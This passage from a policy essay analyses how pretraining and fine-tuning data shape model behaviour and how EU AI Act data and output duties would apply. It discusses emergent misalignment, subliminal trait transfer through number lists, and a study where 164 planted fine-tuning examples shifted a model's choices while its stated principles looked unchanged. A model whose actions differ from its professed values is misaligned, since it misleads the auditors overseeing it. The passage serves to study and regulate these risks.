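The pretraining corpus may influence how far such damage spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models in an artificial world where the researchers controlled all the training data. When the models had seen more examples of bad behaviour in pretraining, the damage from fine-tuning on one narrow bad task spread further to other tasks, at least when the narrow task was hard to learn. A measure of this spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Nobody has repeated the experiment with large models and ordinary language, which would require training many such models from scratch. Tice and colleagues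 tried to prevent this spread by adding good examples to pretraining, but failed.

Some harmful data contain nothing a reader could object to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes work in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second model sometimes showed the same obsession. The paper claims that the effect depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. If so, the risk is narrower than it first appeared, but the firm might well use LoRA. It could check every number without finding an error, so knowing which model had produced them would help more.

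### How post-training can outweigh the corpus

Pretraining teaches a model to give each continuation roughly the probability it has in the corpus. In reinforcement learning, developers instead reward the answers they want, and usually penalise the model for moving far from its earlier probabilities. For two possible answers, A and B, the ideal outcome is

odds after = odds before × *e*<sup>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β</sup>

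The odds are the probability of A divided by that of B, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the rewards, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a pretrained model is four times as likely to call an older nurse "slow to learn" as to call her "experienced". If the reward for "experienced" is higher by 3β, the odds of "slow to learn" fall from 4 to 4 × *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.2. Between these two answers, the model then chooses the prejudiced one 17% of the time instead of 80%. Rewards can also create a prejudice that the corpus did not contain. If the odds start even, a reward that favours "slow to learn" by 3β makes the model choose it 95% of the time.

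If the trainers never reward one answer more than the other, the exponent is zero and the odds from the corpus do not change. Pretraining data should therefore matter most in situations that post-training does not cover. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related theory, in which a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then selects one of them and refines it as the assistant.

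Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with a fictional job in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. They trained a model of roughly 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when this costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same ship. When the two later pointed to different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions with ones that favoured price over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

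In conversation, both versions of the model showed knowledge of the charter and about the same level of support for it. An auditor who only asked them about their principles would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning further weakened the effect of the earlier text. In another model, the text about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues caution that leading companies may use better methods. The pattern still fits the formula well, because the early text determined the outcome only while the later training was neutral between the two motives.

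Post-training can also make a model less like real people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well pretrained models and their post-trained versions predicted people's behaviour. The pretrained version did better in almost every comparison, although the average differences were small. A corpus could therefore represent a population well even if the finished model does not.

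### Representative data and unbiased systems

Comparing the bias in a corpus with the bias in a finished system is difficult. Friedrich and colleagues review several attempts, mostly with image models. Some researchers found that models amplify the biases in their training data, but Seshadri and colleagues found that apparent amplification often arises because the prompts differ from the captions used in training.

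For example, suppose that 75% of the nurses pictured in a data set are women, and that a generator asked for "a nurse" shows a woman 90% of the time. This apparent amplification could come from how the pictures are captioned. If captions mention a nurse's sex mostly when he is a man, women might make up 90% of the pictures labelled simply "a nurse", and the generator would be matching that proportion exactly. Comparable experiments on systems that sort CVs are hard to find, so the link between a biased web corpus and an unfair shortlist rests largely on inference.

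Shen and colleagues argue that representative data are "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. They are not necessary because developers can correct an imbalance during training. If only 40 of the hospital firm's 40,000 applications come from nurses trained in Ukraine, the firm can count each mistake on those applications ten times, giving them the influence of 400 ordinary ones. Representative data are not sufficient because later choices can introduce bias. The system will also learn to discriminate from even a perfect sample of past applicants if the hospitals discriminated against them.

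This argument is strong if "representative" means matching the proportions of the population, but much weaker if it means including enough examples to learn from. Giving more weight to applications from nurses trained in Ukraine adds no new information about them, and it is impossible if the firm has no such applications. The argument also doesn't show that better data are pointless. Hospitals are rightly required to clean their wards, even though cleaning is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a particular patient free of infection.

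Data duties can catch harms that tests of the finished system miss. Almost all of Maini and colleagues' models refused harmful requests straight after safety training, whatever their pretraining data. The success rate of harmful requests to the model pretrained on ordinary web text nearly quadrupled, but only after the harmless mathematics training. Friedrich and colleagues' generators all produced about 1% unsafe images from ordinary prompts, so a tester who used only such prompts would have seen no difference between them.

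Reading the training data can also help with small groups. Four wrongful rejections among 40 nurses are too few to establish an error rate, but a person reading the data might quickly notice that one hospital had rejected every applicant from Ukraine.

However, the researchers discovered their models' hidden differences through better tests, not by reading the corpus. Reading data can also miss things, such as the number lists and a few hundred planted documents among billions. The reply justifies examining data as well as outputs, but it doesn't show that the four quality criteria are the right things to look for.

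### Duties on what systems do

The AI Act also regulates behaviour directly. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and to assess and mitigate risks on a European scale. Article 15 will start to apply on the same dates as Article 10, but Article 55 already applies.

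These duties suit general-purpose models better in one important respect. A firm can test a licensed model without seeing its corpus, and a developer that finds a problem can use whatever remedy works, including adding text instead of removing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls changes to pretraining data powerful but notes that experiments with them are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Tests of a finished model usually give results much sooner.

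Article 15 has weaknesses too, because it does not define "appropriate" and a good overall score can hide poor treatment of a small group. If a system is wrong about 40% of nurses trained in Ukraine, and they make up one applicant in a thousand, those errors add only 0.04 percentage points to its overall error rate. Article 10 partly addresses this problem, because its quality criteria also apply to test data. The criteria may therefore do more good when a firm applies them to the few thousand CVs it tests with than to trillions of words of training text.

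The table asks which duty would have changed each result if the model had been subject to both kinds.

| Experiment | Quality criteria in Article 10(3) | Duties on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing weapons text (O'Brien, Chen) | No, because the text may be accurate and removing it leaves gaps | Yes, if tests revealed dangerous knowledge |
| Training only on the safest pages (Maini) | Could cause the bad result, if the provider treated harmful pages as errors | Yes, if testers fine-tuned the model before attacking it |
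| Adding text about AI (Tice) | No, because novels and research are not errors | Probably, if tests covered such choices |
| Adding forum posts (Li) | Would discourage the mix that worked best | Would let the developer choose the mix by its results |
| Removing unsafe images (Friedrich) | Only if unsafe images count as errors | Yes, if testers used hostile prompts |
| Fine-tuning on flawed code (Betley) | Yes, because the flaws are errors in a coding tool | Only if tests went beyond code |
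| Training on number lists (Cloud) | No | Only if tests happened to cover the trait |
| Adding 164 conflicting examples (Baines) | Yes, if the stated purpose was to follow the charter | Yes, if tests made the two motives conflict |

The quality criteria would have helped most clearly with the flawed code and the conflicting examples. In both cases the data were for fine-tuning, the purpose was known, and the data set was small enough to read. At a minute each, one person could check all 8,192 ship decisions in about 137 hours. The duties on outputs could have helped in nearly every case, but only if somebody had thought of the right test.

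They also have a gap in coverage. Training O'Brien and colleagues' model took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations (6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion). That is about 1/440 of the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so Article 55 would not normally apply to such a model, even if its developer released it with the weapons text left in. If a company built the model into a CV sorter, Article 15 would require the sorter to be accurate and secure, but neither that article nor the quality criteria would clearly require anyone to remove what the model had learned about viruses.
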